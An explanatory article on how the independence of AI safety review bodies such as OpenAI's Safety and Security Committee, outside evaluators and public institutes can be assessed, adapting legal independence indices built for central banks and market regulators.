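# Independence of AI safety review bodies and how it is measured

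## What is an independent AI safety review body?

An AI safety review body is a person, team, committee, trust, firm or public agency that checks the safety of AI systems or of the company that develops them. One example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the committee may halt the release of a model. The board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI appoints the committee's members, and nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

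OpenAI's 2024 *Update on safety and security practices* called the committee "independent", and developers and governments use the same word for most of the bodies they have set up. The word alone does little to establish how independent a body is. Political scientists and economists had the same problem with central banks and market regulators, and they developed definitions and scoring methods that anyone assessing an AI body can use.

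### Independent of whom, and in which decisions

A claim of independence is hard to check unless it specifies who is independent, of whom, and in which decisions. The political scientists Hanretty and Koop, in *Shall the law set them free?* (2012), specify all three when they define a regulator's political independence as the degree to which it takes day-to-day decisions without politicians interfering through inducements or threats, and without considering what politicians would prefer. By this definition, a regulator that guesses what a minister would like and acts on the guess falls short of independence, even if no minister has ever contacted it.

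Hanretty and Koop also leave the scope of an agency's powers out of the definition of independence, although other measures often include it. This seems right, and it matters for AI because a review body can have a lot of power and little independence, or the reverse. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted eleven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or an equivalent evaluation body, and found no such institute with enforcement powers. These institutes are weak, but they may still be independent, since an institute that can only measure and advise might report whatever it finds. A committee that could veto every release would be powerful but not independent if it used the veto only when the chief executive approved.

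Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, write that regulators face pressure from both elected politicians and the firms they regulate. An AI review body may face pressure from the government, the developer's management and investors, and whoever pays the reviewer. Independence from one of these can go with closeness to another. Hanretty and Koop discuss Maggetti's conjecture that an agency cannot serve both politicians and industry, so relying on industry may strengthen it against politicians. A public AI institute that was independent of its ministry but relied on developers' goodwill for access to their models would fit that pattern, and a single score that averaged the two relationships would hide it. Gilardi and Maggetti also treat independence as a matter of degree, since no organisation forms its preferences in isolation.

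An outside evaluator may be free to choose its tests but have no say over which version of a model it sees or what it may publish afterwards. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models act covertly against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces Apollo's account of its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. Apollo therefore has considerable freedom over its conclusions but less over the evidence it can publish to support them.

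### Five kinds of review body

The internal team is the closest to the work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, may review the company's judgements about risk, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Managers hire and pay the team's members and can dismiss them, so management is the obvious threat to their independence. Dismissals can also influence people who keep their jobs. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026) that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak. The three are parties to the dispute, but the effect they describe does not depend on who was right about the firings.

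A board committee or trust sits above management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains, by analogy with other high-risk industries, that its purpose is to separate the people who assess a risk from the people who decide whether to take it, so that commercial pressure does not override the assessment. The study cites the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a form of oversight outside the board of directors. Fellow directors, investors with votes or bargaining power, and management can all threaten the independence of such a body. Management usually controls what part-time overseers see. In OpenAI's 2024 description of its committee, for example, company leaders brief the members on safety evaluations.

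Outside evaluators are separate organisations, commercial or nonprofit, that test models or audit a developer's practices. They depend on the developer for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. Developers can also influence evaluators through money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that an auditor's payment should not depend on the result and that lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit. It makes the second recommendation because many of the people competent to do the work own shares in the developers.

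Some proposals would have governments license or designate evaluators as independent verification organizations (IVOs), which assess AI systems against set criteria. Licensing may reduce the developer's influence over the evaluator, but it also gives the licensing authority influence. An evaluator with no financial stake could still favour a particular result for political or ideological reasons. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) distinguishes these conflicts of interest, which are harder to identify and contain, from financial ones, which disclosure and recusal can manage.

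An external review board is a standing panel outside the developer that judges the developer's decisions or explanations but does not test models itself. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is an example from outside AI safety. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes such a board for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Its members would come from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that deploys AI. They would read developers' answers about who can stop a system and publish which answers hold up. The proposal tests the board's independence by asking who can remove a member and who pays them. This test suggests that the most likely threat to independence comes from the board's founders and funders, especially if the founder is the company under review.

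Public institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are state bodies that test models and advise governments. The government in power can influence them by setting their budgets and mandates and choosing their leaders. Developers can also influence them where testing depends on voluntary access to the developers' models.

One person can hold two of these positions at once. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a senior technical adviser at CAISI, to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. According to the announcement, he will recuse himself in his government post from matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal protects CAISI's work from his tie to OpenAI, but it does not affect whether the committee can resist OpenAI's management.

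### Independence on paper and in practice

Legal independence, also called formal or *de jure* independence, is the protection from outside control that a statute, charter or contract gives a review body. Actual or *de facto* independence is how far the body decides without interference in practice. An assessor can read about legal independence in a document but has to infer actual independence from what people do, which takes longer and is more open to dispute.

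The indices that scholars built for central banks, and later for regulators, score legal independence, mainly on the rules for appointment, tenure, dismissal and override. Appointment rules set who chooses the members. In the scheme that Gilardi and Maggetti describe, appointment by one minister counts as weaker protection than a procedure involving more parties. Tenure rules set how long members serve and whether they can serve again. Longer terms count in favour of independence, while a member who hopes for renewal has a reason to please whoever grants it. Dismissal rules set whether someone can remove a member at will or only for stated causes. Override rules set whether anyone can reverse, suspend or ignore the body's decisions.

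The power to rewrite the body's mandate also counts as override, since someone who cannot reverse a decision may be able to take away the body's authority to make it. For example, the California memorandum requires OpenAI's nonprofit to give the Attorney General advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but that clause does not require his consent.

Gilardi's scheme also covers the source of the budget, control over staff and whether members may hold other offices. For an outside evaluator with no fixed term and no appointing minister, funding and access could easily matter more than the four core items. A method designed for central banks may need new items to fit an AI review body.

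Legal text can make an agency look less or more independent than it is. Hanretty and Koop note that drafters in Commonwealth countries typically give ministers broad powers over agencies but intend them only for unexpected situations, so the statute understates the agency's independence. Elsewhere, politicians are used to ignoring provisions they find onerous, so the statute overstates it. A coder who reads only the text cannot tell these situations apart.

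### Why anyone would tie their own hands

A government or company that grants a reviewer independence gives up some control. The main explanation for why it would do so is the theory of credible commitment. Suppose a developer promises in spring to hold back its next model until certain safeguards work. In autumn, a rival releases a comparable model and customers begin to leave, so the developer is tempted to relax the promise or interpret it generously. Outsiders can foresee this in spring, so they trust the promise less from the start. If the developer instead hands the decision to a reviewer whose pay and position do not depend on the release, the promise is immediately more credible, because the person who will face the temptation no longer decides.

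Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce differs from the best one to carry out once others have relied on the announcement. Gilardi and Maggetti apply the argument to the opening of state monopolies to competition. They argue that private investors would enter the market only if they believed politicians would not manipulate the rules afterwards, and that an independent regulator was a way to persuade them.

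Something like the spring-and-autumn story may have happened at OpenAI. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, left the safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities to a later update. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the company classed its Astra model as critical in cyber operations before making that update, and improvised the protections. The group also acknowledges that OpenAI paused some work on the model and promised new safeguards. The case therefore shows a company writing its rules at the moment of temptation, which a commitment device is meant to prevent, rather than simply dropping them under pressure.

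The theory has a gap, though, because whoever delegates a decision can often take it back, so the temptation to interfere remains. Hanretty and Koop list reasons why politicians might refrain. They may believe that independent agencies decide better, want someone else to blame for unpopular decisions, think interference improper, or fear criticism for it. None of these reasons is a legal barrier, and it is an open question how strongly each would restrain a company racing its competitors.

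Gilardi and Maggetti report that independent regulators also spread partly by imitation. Once enough countries and sectors had them, they became the default, and governments had to justify not creating one. In their interpretation, credibility explains how much independence governments grant better than it explains why they create agencies at all. If AI developers behave similarly, the existence of an "independent" committee is weak evidence that a company wants to bind itself. The rules for appointing the committee's members and overriding its decisions are somewhat better evidence.

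### What insulation costs

Insulation is the set of rules that make a body hard to influence, replace or overrule. These rules protect office holders even if they are bad at the job. A rule that stops a chief executive from dismissing a stubborn reviewer also stops anyone from dismissing a reviewer who is lazy or approves every model. There is also a democratic objection to insulating public bodies. Gilardi and Maggetti observe that the spread of independent regulators puts more decisions in the hands of unelected people whom elected officials do not directly control.

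Administrative law, which governs public agencies, has long dealt with this problem. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) is mainly about delegating governance tasks to AI systems, but its description of agencies also applies to human reviewers. Agencies know more about their field than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and they may drift from their original goals. The legal response has been to specify when a legislature may delegate, what it may delegate, and which procedures the agency must follow. For instance, an overseer can enforce an agency's duty to give reasons without having the power to dictate its conclusion.

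Strict separation can also make a review body less competent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers evaluators who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee, concludes that excluding everyone with past ties to a frontier developer would probably be impractical and undesirable. It proposes instead that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and receive no rewards that depend on the outcome. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly says that auditors should be free of commercial and political influence but subject to credible oversight themselves. Auditors can meet both conditions as long as the company they audit does not oversee them. More insulation is therefore not always better, and a high score for legal independence does not measure the quality of a body's reviews.

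### From a text to a result

A score of this kind is useful only if it is reliable and valid. It is reliable to the degree that different coders, or the same coder on two occasions, give the same text the same score. It is valid to the degree that it measures what its makers claim it measures. Two coders might agree perfectly that a charter grants six-year terms and protects members from dismissal, but the resulting score would still be a poor measure of actual independence if the members did whatever management wanted. Heavy disagreement between coders also reduces validity, because the score then depends too much on who did the coding to measure much else.

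Careful coders could reasonably record different powers for the same private body if they worked from different documents. OpenAI's 2024 update gives the committee authority to delay a release "along with the full board", while the 2025 memorandum says the committee itself can require a halt. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, which would help settle which powers it has.

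Predictive validity is how well the score forecasts conduct or results, and it is the kind of validity that matters most for safety. Hanretty and Koop describe the belief in independent regulators as a bet that provisions in a statute lead to independent behaviour, that this behaviour changes decisions, and that those decisions improve outcomes. In an AI review body, for example, a rule against arbitrary dismissal would have to make reviewers more willing to object. Their objections would have to delay or change some releases, and those delays or changes would have to prevent harm.

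A review body's legal protections, its decisions and their effects on safety each need separate evidence. Not For Private Gain reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay of models twice. His testimony is evidence about the committee's decisions, but it does not establish whether the committee's legal protections had anything to do with the requests or whether the delays made anyone safer. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which amounts to starting with the effects. But those effects are hard to attribute to legal protections. A company whose leaders already worry about safety may write a strong charter and also release its models cautiously, so the two would go together even if the charter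 had changed nothing.

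## How is a law turned into an independence score?

To compute a legal index, researchers choose which text to read, list the items to look for in it, and write an ordered set of possible answers for each item. They then give each answer a value between 0 and 1, decide how much weight each item should have, and add up the weighted values. Most of the judgement goes into designing this scheme. Using it to code another law is fairly mechanical, at least where the law is clear.

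Suppose a government creates an AI safety board by statute. Members serve five years, and the cabinet appoints them collectively. The government may dismiss a member only for reasons unrelated to policy, such as a criminal conviction, but it may overrule the board's decisions whenever it likes. On a widely used set of scales for central banks, these four rules score 0.50, 0.25, 0.83 and 0, according to a published coding table. Their simple mean is 0.395.

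### The central bank index of 1992

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti published that table in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). They coded the central bank laws of up to 72 countries in four periods between 1950 and 1989, recording only a few narrow and fairly precise features from each written charter. They deliberately left out what they knew about how governments applied the law, which they measured separately. These limits reduce the number of subjective judgments, although they concede that some remain.

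The table has 16 items in four groups. The first group covers the bank's chief executive, usually called the governor: the length of the term, who appoints the governor, who may dismiss the governor and on what grounds, and whether the governor may hold another government office. The second group covers policy: who formulates it, who has the final word in a conflict with the government, and whether the bank has an active role in the government's budget. The third group is a single item on how prominent price stability is among the bank's legal objectives. The remaining eight items cover limits on lending to the government, since a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can push it into creating money.

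For every item the authors wrote a list of answers, ordered by how much independence they expected each to give. These are the full scales for the governor's term, appointment and dismissal, and for conflicts over policy:

| Item | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Term of office | Longer than eight years | 1.00 |
| | Six to eight years | 0.75 |
| | Five years | 0.50 |
| | Four years | 0.25 |
| | Shorter than four years, or as long as the appointer wishes | 0.00 |
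| Who appoints | The bank's own board | 1.00 |
| | A council of the bank's board, the executive and the legislature | 0.75 |
| | The legislature | 0.50 |
| | The executive collectively | 0.25 |
| | One or two members of the executive | 0.00 |
| Dismissal | The law does not provide for it | 1.00 |
| | Allowed only on grounds that have nothing to do with policy | 0.83 |
| | Left to the bank's own board | 0.67 |
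| | At the legislature's discretion | 0.50 |
| | Unconditional, by the legislature | 0.33 |
| | At the executive's discretion | 0.17 |
| | Unconditional, by the executive | 0.00 |
| Final word in a conflict | The bank, on matters the law clearly defines as its objectives | 1.00 |
| | The government, on matters outside the bank's clear goals or when the bank is internally divided | 0.80 |
| | A council of the bank, the executive and the legislature | 0.60 |
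| | The legislature, on policy issues | 0.40 |
| | The executive, on policy issues, with due process and a possible protest by the bank | 0.20 |
| | The executive, unconditionally | 0.00 |

All four values for the invented board match this table. The only departure is that the coder has to apply the governor's rows to each board member, because the scales describe a single governor.

The values are evenly spaced, a convention that makes the answers easy to add. A question with five possible answers has steps of 0.25, one with six has steps of 0.20, and one with seven has steps of about 0.17. The order of the answers is fairly easy to defend, since most people would agree that a governor whom the executive can dismiss at will has less protection than one who can be dismissed only for misconduct. The equal distances are harder to defend. Moving the power of appointment from one minister to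 the whole cabinet earns 0.25, as much as moving it from the legislature to a mixed council, but nothing in any statute shows that these two reforms matter equally.

### Weighting and adding

The score is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the values of the n items, each between 0 and 1, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, which add up to 1, so S is also between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.25 on each of the four items, the AI board's score is 0.25 × (0.50 + 0.25 + 0.83 + 0) = 0.395.

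Cukierman and colleagues added in two stages. They began by reducing the 16 items to eight variables. The governor variable is the simple mean of its four items. In the policy variable, the final word in a conflict counts for half, and the other two items count for a quarter each. The last four lending items form one variable by simple average, and the other five items stand as they are. The authors then combined the eight variables with these weights:

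| Variable | Items in it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 4 | 0.20 |
| Policy formulation | 3 | 0.15 |
| Objectives | 1 | 0.15 |
| Limits on advances (loans without securities) | 1 | 0.15 |
| Limits on lending through securities | 1 | 0.10 |
| Who sets the terms of lending | 1 | 0.10 |
| Who may borrow | 1 | 0.05 |
| Form of the limit, maturity, interest rate, purchases of new government securities | 4 | 0.10 |

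West Germany's law in the 1980s is an example. The governor's four codes were 1.00 for the term, 0.75 for appointment, 1.00 for dismissal and 0 for other offices, with a mean of 0.69. The policy variable scored 0.67 and objectives scored 1.00. On lending, the first three variables each scored 0.67, the range of borrowers scored 0.33, and the last variable scored 0.56. The weighted sum is 0.69, the highest score of the decade. Poland had the lowest, at 0.10, and the median was about a third for both industrial and developing countries.

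An item's share of the final score is its weight within its variable times the variable's weight. Dismissal is a quarter of a variable weighted at 0.20, so it contributes 0.05. The rule on who has the final word in a conflict contributes 0.075. These two items and the rules on term and appointment together make up 22.5 percent of the index, while limits on lending make up 50 percent.

This makes more sense given that Cukierman and colleagues used independence to mean the freedom to pursue price stability even when that conflicts with other things the government wants. They acknowledge that the objectives item captures the strictness of the mandate more than the bank's distance from politicians. The index therefore can't be applied to AI bodies without changes. The objectives item has a plausible counterpart, since a board with safety as its only goal could score higher than one that must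 also promote the national AI industry, just as a bank that must also pursue full employment scores only 0.40. But the lending items, which carry half of the weight, have no obvious counterpart. For the same reason, a score of 0.395 doesn't show that the invented board is more independent than the median central bank.

The authors chose the weights they "considered most plausible" and report that an equally weighted index correlates highly with theirs. This is reassuring for central banks, but the correlation may not hold for bodies whose protections vary in other ways. Users also need to know which weights their version of the index uses. Romelli (2024), in *Notes on the Central Bank Independence*, the guide to a newer index, puts the share of lending limits in the older one at 62.5 percent. Equal weights on the eight variables would give that share, since five of them concern lending, but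 the lending weights printed in 1992 add up to 50 percent.

The way rules are grouped into variables can change a score even if the rules stay the same. In the 1992 scheme, the AI board's term, appointment and dismissal rules belong to one variable, with a mean of 0.53, and the override rule belongs to another, with a value of 0. If a coder keeps the original weights of 0.20 and 0.15 and scales them up to add to 1, the board scores 0.30, compared with 0.395 under the simple mean. Strictly, four items are also too few, because the answers for every central bank scored in the 1992 study covered at least 0.7 of the total weight, and the board's two variables cover 0.35.

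A weighted sum also lets a strong protection make up for a missing one. Compare the board with a rival whose members serve four-year terms. A single minister appoints them and can dismiss them at will, but no one can reverse their decisions. The rival's values are 0.25, 0, 0 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.31, so it ranks below the board that the government can overrule whenever it likes. This order may not be right. If the government always overrules a board, its members can do little more than publish their disagreement, however secure their positions are. Members who are easily dismissed but have the final word might stop something dangerous once before the minister replaces them. Other ways of combining items, such as taking the lowest value, would give both boards zero.

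### The same method for regulators

Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, adapted the central bank index to agencies that regulate markets and products. The lending limits and the price stability objective had to go. In their place he added items on the agency's board, on its obligations to government and parliament, and on its money and staff. The result has 21 items in five dimensions:

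| Dimension | Items | Weight of each item |
|---|---|---|
| Agency head | Term; appointment; dismissal; other government offices; renewal; whether the law requires independence of the appointee | 0.033 |
| Members of the management board | The same six | 0.033 |
| Government and parliament | Whether the law states that the agency is independent; obligations to the government; obligations to parliament; who other than a court can overturn decisions | 0.05 |
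| Finance and organisation | Source of the budget; control of the budget; internal organisation; personnel policy | 0.05 |
| Regulatory competencies | Who has the power to regulate | 0.20 |

Some of the new answers are debatable. An agency funded by fees from the firms it regulates scores 1.00 for the source of its budget, while one funded by the government scores 0. This makes sense if the only threat to independence is the government. An AI evaluator that took all its income from developers would also score 1.00, so anyone worried about pressure from developers would have to reverse the scale or add a separate one.

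Each dimension counts for 0.20, and the items within a dimension count equally. Gilardi writes that any way of combining the dimensions is "unavoidably arbitrary", so he chose the simplest. Individual items have very unequal weights because the dimensions have different numbers of items. The single item on regulatory competencies counts as much as all six rules about the agency head combined, and four times as much as the item on who can overturn decisions.

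Gilardi's item on an agency's competencies arguably measures its powers, which Hanretty and Koop exclude from the definition of independence. An agency with purely consultative competencies gets 0 for the whole dimension, so it cannot score above 0.80 however well the law protects it. This limit would apply to most public AI institutes that only test and advise. A researcher who wants to know whether such an institute can report freely would do better to drop the dimension and record powers separately.

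Romelli's index for central banks weights individual questions even more unequally. It spreads 42 questions over six equally weighted dimensions. One dimension has a single question about price stability, and another has 14 questions about the governor and the board. The price stability question therefore counts 14 times as much as the question about dismissing the governor.

On Gilardi's scales, the invented AI board's five-year term scores 0.60, because he reserves 0 for members with no fixed term and gives short fixed terms 0.20. Appointment by the government collectively still scores 0.25. Dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy drops to 0.67, since his scale has four answers and the older one has seven. The government's unconditional power to overturn decisions still scores 0. The simple mean is 0.38, which is close to the earlier 0.395 only because the changes in the term and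 dismissal scores nearly cancel. If the coder groups the rules by Gilardi's dimensions, the three rules on members average 0.51 and the override rule scores 0, so the mean of the two dimensions is 0.25.

Gilardi first scored 33 regulators in seven countries. Averaging his published scores by sector gives the following picture, with the last column leaving out cases where a ministry regulated directly and therefore scored 0:

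| Sector | Regulators | Lowest to highest | Mean | Mean without ministries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 7 | 0.36 to 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Financial markets | 7 | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Electricity | 7 | 0.00 to 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 5 | 0.00 to 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Food safety | 7 | 0.00 to 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) extended the count to 106 regulators in 17 countries and added competition and environmental regulation. The mean score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. Telecommunications and electricity regulators scored on average about twice as high as those for pharmaceuticals, food safety and the environment. After controlling for some features of national politics, the gap was 0.32, and financial and competition regulators scored 0.22 higher than the same group. These gaps and the overall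 mean imply averages of roughly 0.57 for telecommunications and electricity, 0.47 for finance and competition, and 0.25 for the rest.

The pattern fits the theory of credible commitment, because money spent on cables and power stations is hard to withdraw. There are exceptions. Sweden's pharmaceuticals regulator scored 0.69 while Spain's electricity regulator scored 0.44, and Gilardi says credibility cannot explain this.

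In 23 of the 106 cases, a ministry did the regulating and no separate authority existed, so the score was zero. Without these cases, the mean rises from 0.41 to 0.52. Part of the difference between sectors therefore reflects whether a government created an agency at all, not how well it protected the agency. Gilardi also ran a model that separates these two decisions. In that model, utilities were only 0.13 ahead among existing agencies and the other sector difference disappeared, although he has little confidence in the estimates. The same issue would arise in a ranking of AI review bodies. A country without an AI institute could get a zero or be left out of the table, and that choice would affect the average.

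### Silence, vague clauses and other laws

Real statutes have gaps, and the designers of an index must decide how to score them. In the 1992 table, "no provision for dismissal" is worth 1.00, the maximum, presumably on the view that nobody may use a power that the law does not grant. On Gilardi's scale, the absence of specific provisions is worth 0.33, and only a law that makes dismissal impossible earns 1.00. If the clause protecting the AI board's members from dismissal were deleted and the statute's other rules stayed the same, the board's score would rise to 0.44 on the older scales and fall to 0.30 on Gilardi's.

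Either reading of a statute that is silent on dismissal could be right, depending on the country. If general principles of law let whoever appoints an official also remove that official, silence offers no protection. Otherwise, silence may protect the official better than an explicit list of grounds, because a list at least provides a way to begin dismissal. A coder who looks only at the founding statute cannot tell which case applies, so a fixed value is used in place of legal research.

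The 1992 table follows no single principle in scoring a law's other omissions. A law with no rule against the governor holding another office gets 0 on that item. A law that does not mention the maturity of loans to the government also gets 0, but one that does not mention interest on those loans gets 0.25, which Romelli later raised to 0.50. A charter with no stated objectives gets 0.20, more than a charter whose objectives omit price stability, probably because a bank with no objectives may still choose to fight inflation, while a bank with other duties may have to put them first. Each of these scores is defensible, but a coder could not guess them without the manual.

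Many central bank laws had no separate clause on conflicts with the government. For these laws, Cukierman and colleagues coded their overall impression from reading the whole law. If it seemed that the government set the guidelines and the bank simply followed them, the bank got a low value. This departs from their preference for narrow and precise features, and it affects the item closest to an override rule.

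In other cases they treated an item as missing and spread its weight proportionally over the rest of the group. The group's score is then the sum of wᵢxᵢ over the items that have an answer, divided by the sum of their weights. For the United States they had no code for who formulates monetary policy, so the weight of the item on who has the final word rose from a half to two thirds of the policy variable. This is equivalent to assuming that the missing item would have scored the weighted average of the others in its group. For the AI board with no dismissal clause, it gives (0.50 + 0.25 + 0) / 3 = 0.25, lower than either of the scores above.

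Vague clauses need a threshold or a definition. The 1992 table gives 15 percent of government revenue as an example to separate strict from loose limits on lending. Its dismissal scale is less helpful, because dismissal "at executive's discretion" (0.17) is hard to distinguish from unconditional dismissal by the executive (0). Romelli reworded the 0.17 category as dismissal by the executive for policy reasons, and gave incapability and breaking the law as examples of non-policy grounds.

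Even with better wording, the coder has to decide what a clause covers. Suppose the AI board's statute allowed dismissal for "failure to perform the duties of office". One coder might take this to mean absence or illness and enter 0.83. Another might think a government could use it against a member who kept blocking releases, and enter 0.17. The board's mean would be 0.395 for the first coder and 0.23 for the second. A manual with examples can reduce this disagreement but cannot remove it.

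A coder may also miss relevant rules in other laws. Cukierman and colleagues used only the charter, which kept the task manageable and treated every country alike, but their score leaves out relevant rules found elsewhere, such as in a constitution or a civil service act. If a general law overrode the AI board's own statute and allowed the cabinet to dismiss any public appointee at will, the correct value for dismissal would be 0 and the mean would fall to 0.19, even though the founding statute would still appear to protect the members.

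Gilardi instead sent questionnaires to agency officials, because he could not always find the statutes or read their language. He asked only about formal legal procedures. Officials are more likely than an outsider to know about a rule in another act. But they may also describe the usual practice instead of what the law says, and a reader of the final score cannot check which they described.

Amendments also complicate scoring, because a charter may no longer be in force as first written. The 1992 index used whichever version of a law was in force for at least half of the decade. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) applied the 1992 items year by year to 192 countries from 1970 to 2023, which required much more research. Garriga coded or supervised the coding of over 2,400 documents. When a law mentioned changing or replacing an older one, she searched for the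 older law by number, title or date, and she compared consolidated versions to find what had changed. She identified over 1,100 laws that reformed some aspect of a central bank, of which only 441 affected independence as the index measures it.

For 577 country-years, Garriga knew from other sources that a central bank existed or had been reformed but found no legislation to code, so she gave them no score. Leaving cases out is more honest than guessing, but it can bias the results if the missing texts belong to a particular kind of country. Her own additions suggest that they do. The countries that earlier datasets left out tended to have less independent central banks, so averages from those smaller samples were probably too high. The same bias could easily arise with private AI review bodies if the companies that publish their charters are also the ones with the most protections.

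## Do the legal indices measure independence consistently?

Two careful indices can give the same central bank quite different scores, mostly because their makers interpreted the law differently and chose different criteria. Mangano (1998), in *Measuring Central Bank Independence*, compared the two indices economists used most at the time. He found an "impressive" spread in how their makers interpreted the laws and a "major" spread in the criteria they chose, but a negligible spread in how they weighted those criteria.

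Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini published an index of central bank independence in 1991 that mostly adds up the answers to fifteen yes-or-no questions. Cukierman and colleagues published another in 1992. By Mangano's count, which Romelli (2022) cites in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, 40 percent of the criteria in the 1991 index do not appear in the 1992 one. A shared criterion can also produce different scores. A governor's five-year term earns 0.50 on the 1992 index and nothing on the 1991 index, which gives credit only for terms longer than five years.

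Because of these differences, an economist who found an effect with one index could easily have missed it with another. When Mangano related the rankings from various indices to average inflation and other variables, 87.5 percent of the coefficients were not statistically significant.

### How far coders agree

For *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* (2012), Hanretty and Koop surveyed 502 regulators around the world about the rules in their statutes and gathered data on 175. To test agreement, they also read the statutes of twenty European competition authorities themselves and compared their answers with the survey answers. Over 616 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two sets of answers therefore disagreed about a fifth as much as they would have by chance.

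This agreement is fairly good. Part of the remaining disagreement arose because Hanretty and Koop often could not tell from a statute whether a nomination was binding, while the officials usually knew. However, an alpha for a whole questionnaire combines easy items, such as term length, with hard ones, such as grounds for dismissal. If the disagreement is mostly about dismissal and override, it affects the rules that matter most. The alpha also measures agreement between officials and researchers, so it is only indirect evidence of how well two outsiders would agree on an AI board's charter.

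For the index in *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence*, published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Adrian, Khan and Menand (2024) had two research officers score the laws and cross-check each other's work. Reviewers then looked at ambiguous cases and a random sample. Adrian and colleagues do not report how often the officers agreed before cross-checking. They found that several central banks had named price stability as their primary objective in a survey, although the legal texts suggested otherwise. An index based on questionnaires would have recorded price stability as those banks' primary objective.

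In *Measuring independence*, Irion and Ledger (2013) present a scoring tool for media regulators that covers both law and practice. They warn that results can vary depending on who applies the tool, and recommend that a panel of experts with different interests apply it together. A panel probably reduces individual bias, but another panel might still reach a different score.

Changing coders also distorts comparisons over time. Romelli criticises research that compared 1989 scores with scores recomputed for 2003, because a different reading of an unchanged charter can look like a reform. He instead recomputed his own index for every year in which a country changed its central bank law. Of 2,490 legislative changes, 286 altered the score. Anyone tracking AI developers' charters from year to year would likewise have to rescore the old versions under the same rules.

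### Which items carry information

Even if coders always agreed, they could be coding the wrong items. To find out which items are useful, Hanretty and Koop applied a latent trait model, which test designers use for exams. Designers can't observe a student's ability directly, so they infer it from the pattern of answers. A question that strong and weak students get right equally often doesn't help tell them apart.

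In the model, each regulator's answer to each item depends on an unobserved quantity:

x*ᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here θᵢ is the legal independence of regulator i, αⱼ sets the general level of answers to item j, βⱼ is how strongly the answers depend on independence, and εᵢⱼ is random error. Cut-off points divide x* into the answers a coder can record. For example, x* has to pass one cut-off for the coder to record a four-year term of office and a higher one for a five-year term. Hanretty and Koop estimated the β values and the cut-offs from the data, so they did not have to choose weights or assume that the steps between answers were equal. They still had to assume an order for the answers, but a negative β suggests the order may be wrong.

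They used the items in Gilardi's index, and four of them had a β near zero or below it:

- who appoints the agency's head
- who appoints its board members
- what it must report to the legislature
- whether it has exclusive competence in its field

Regulators whose leaders the executive appointed tended to have more protection on the other items. When Hanretty and Koop dropped all four items and estimated the model again, the most informative item was the term of board members. They suggest that a researcher who could know only one fact about an agency should ask for that one.

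The result for exclusive competence supports the view that an agency's powers are separate from its independence. Some earlier indices for telecommunications regulators gave more points to regulators with greater powers to intervene in disputes between networks. If high-scoring regulators then produced better results, nobody could tell whether their independence or their powers were the reason. Combining the two in one score also makes it impossible to study whether governments grant less independence to agencies with more power.

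Hanretty and Koop also used the model to test how to treat silence in a statute. They counted "no specific provision" as a separate answer and checked where it ranked among the others. Silence about the term of office indicated low independence, but silence about dismissal did not, since agencies without a dismissal clause could be more independent than those with a weak one. They therefore suggest treating silence as missing data, which seems better than giving it a fixed value.

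A low β is a weaker reason to drop appointment rules than it looks. It shows that an item does not vary together with the others, but the item may still matter. Suppose governments grant long terms and strong protection from dismissal only when a minister chooses the members. Appointment by a minister would then go together with other protections, as it did in the data, and the minister could still fill the board with allies. Hanretty and Koop themselves allow that appointment may be related to actual independence.

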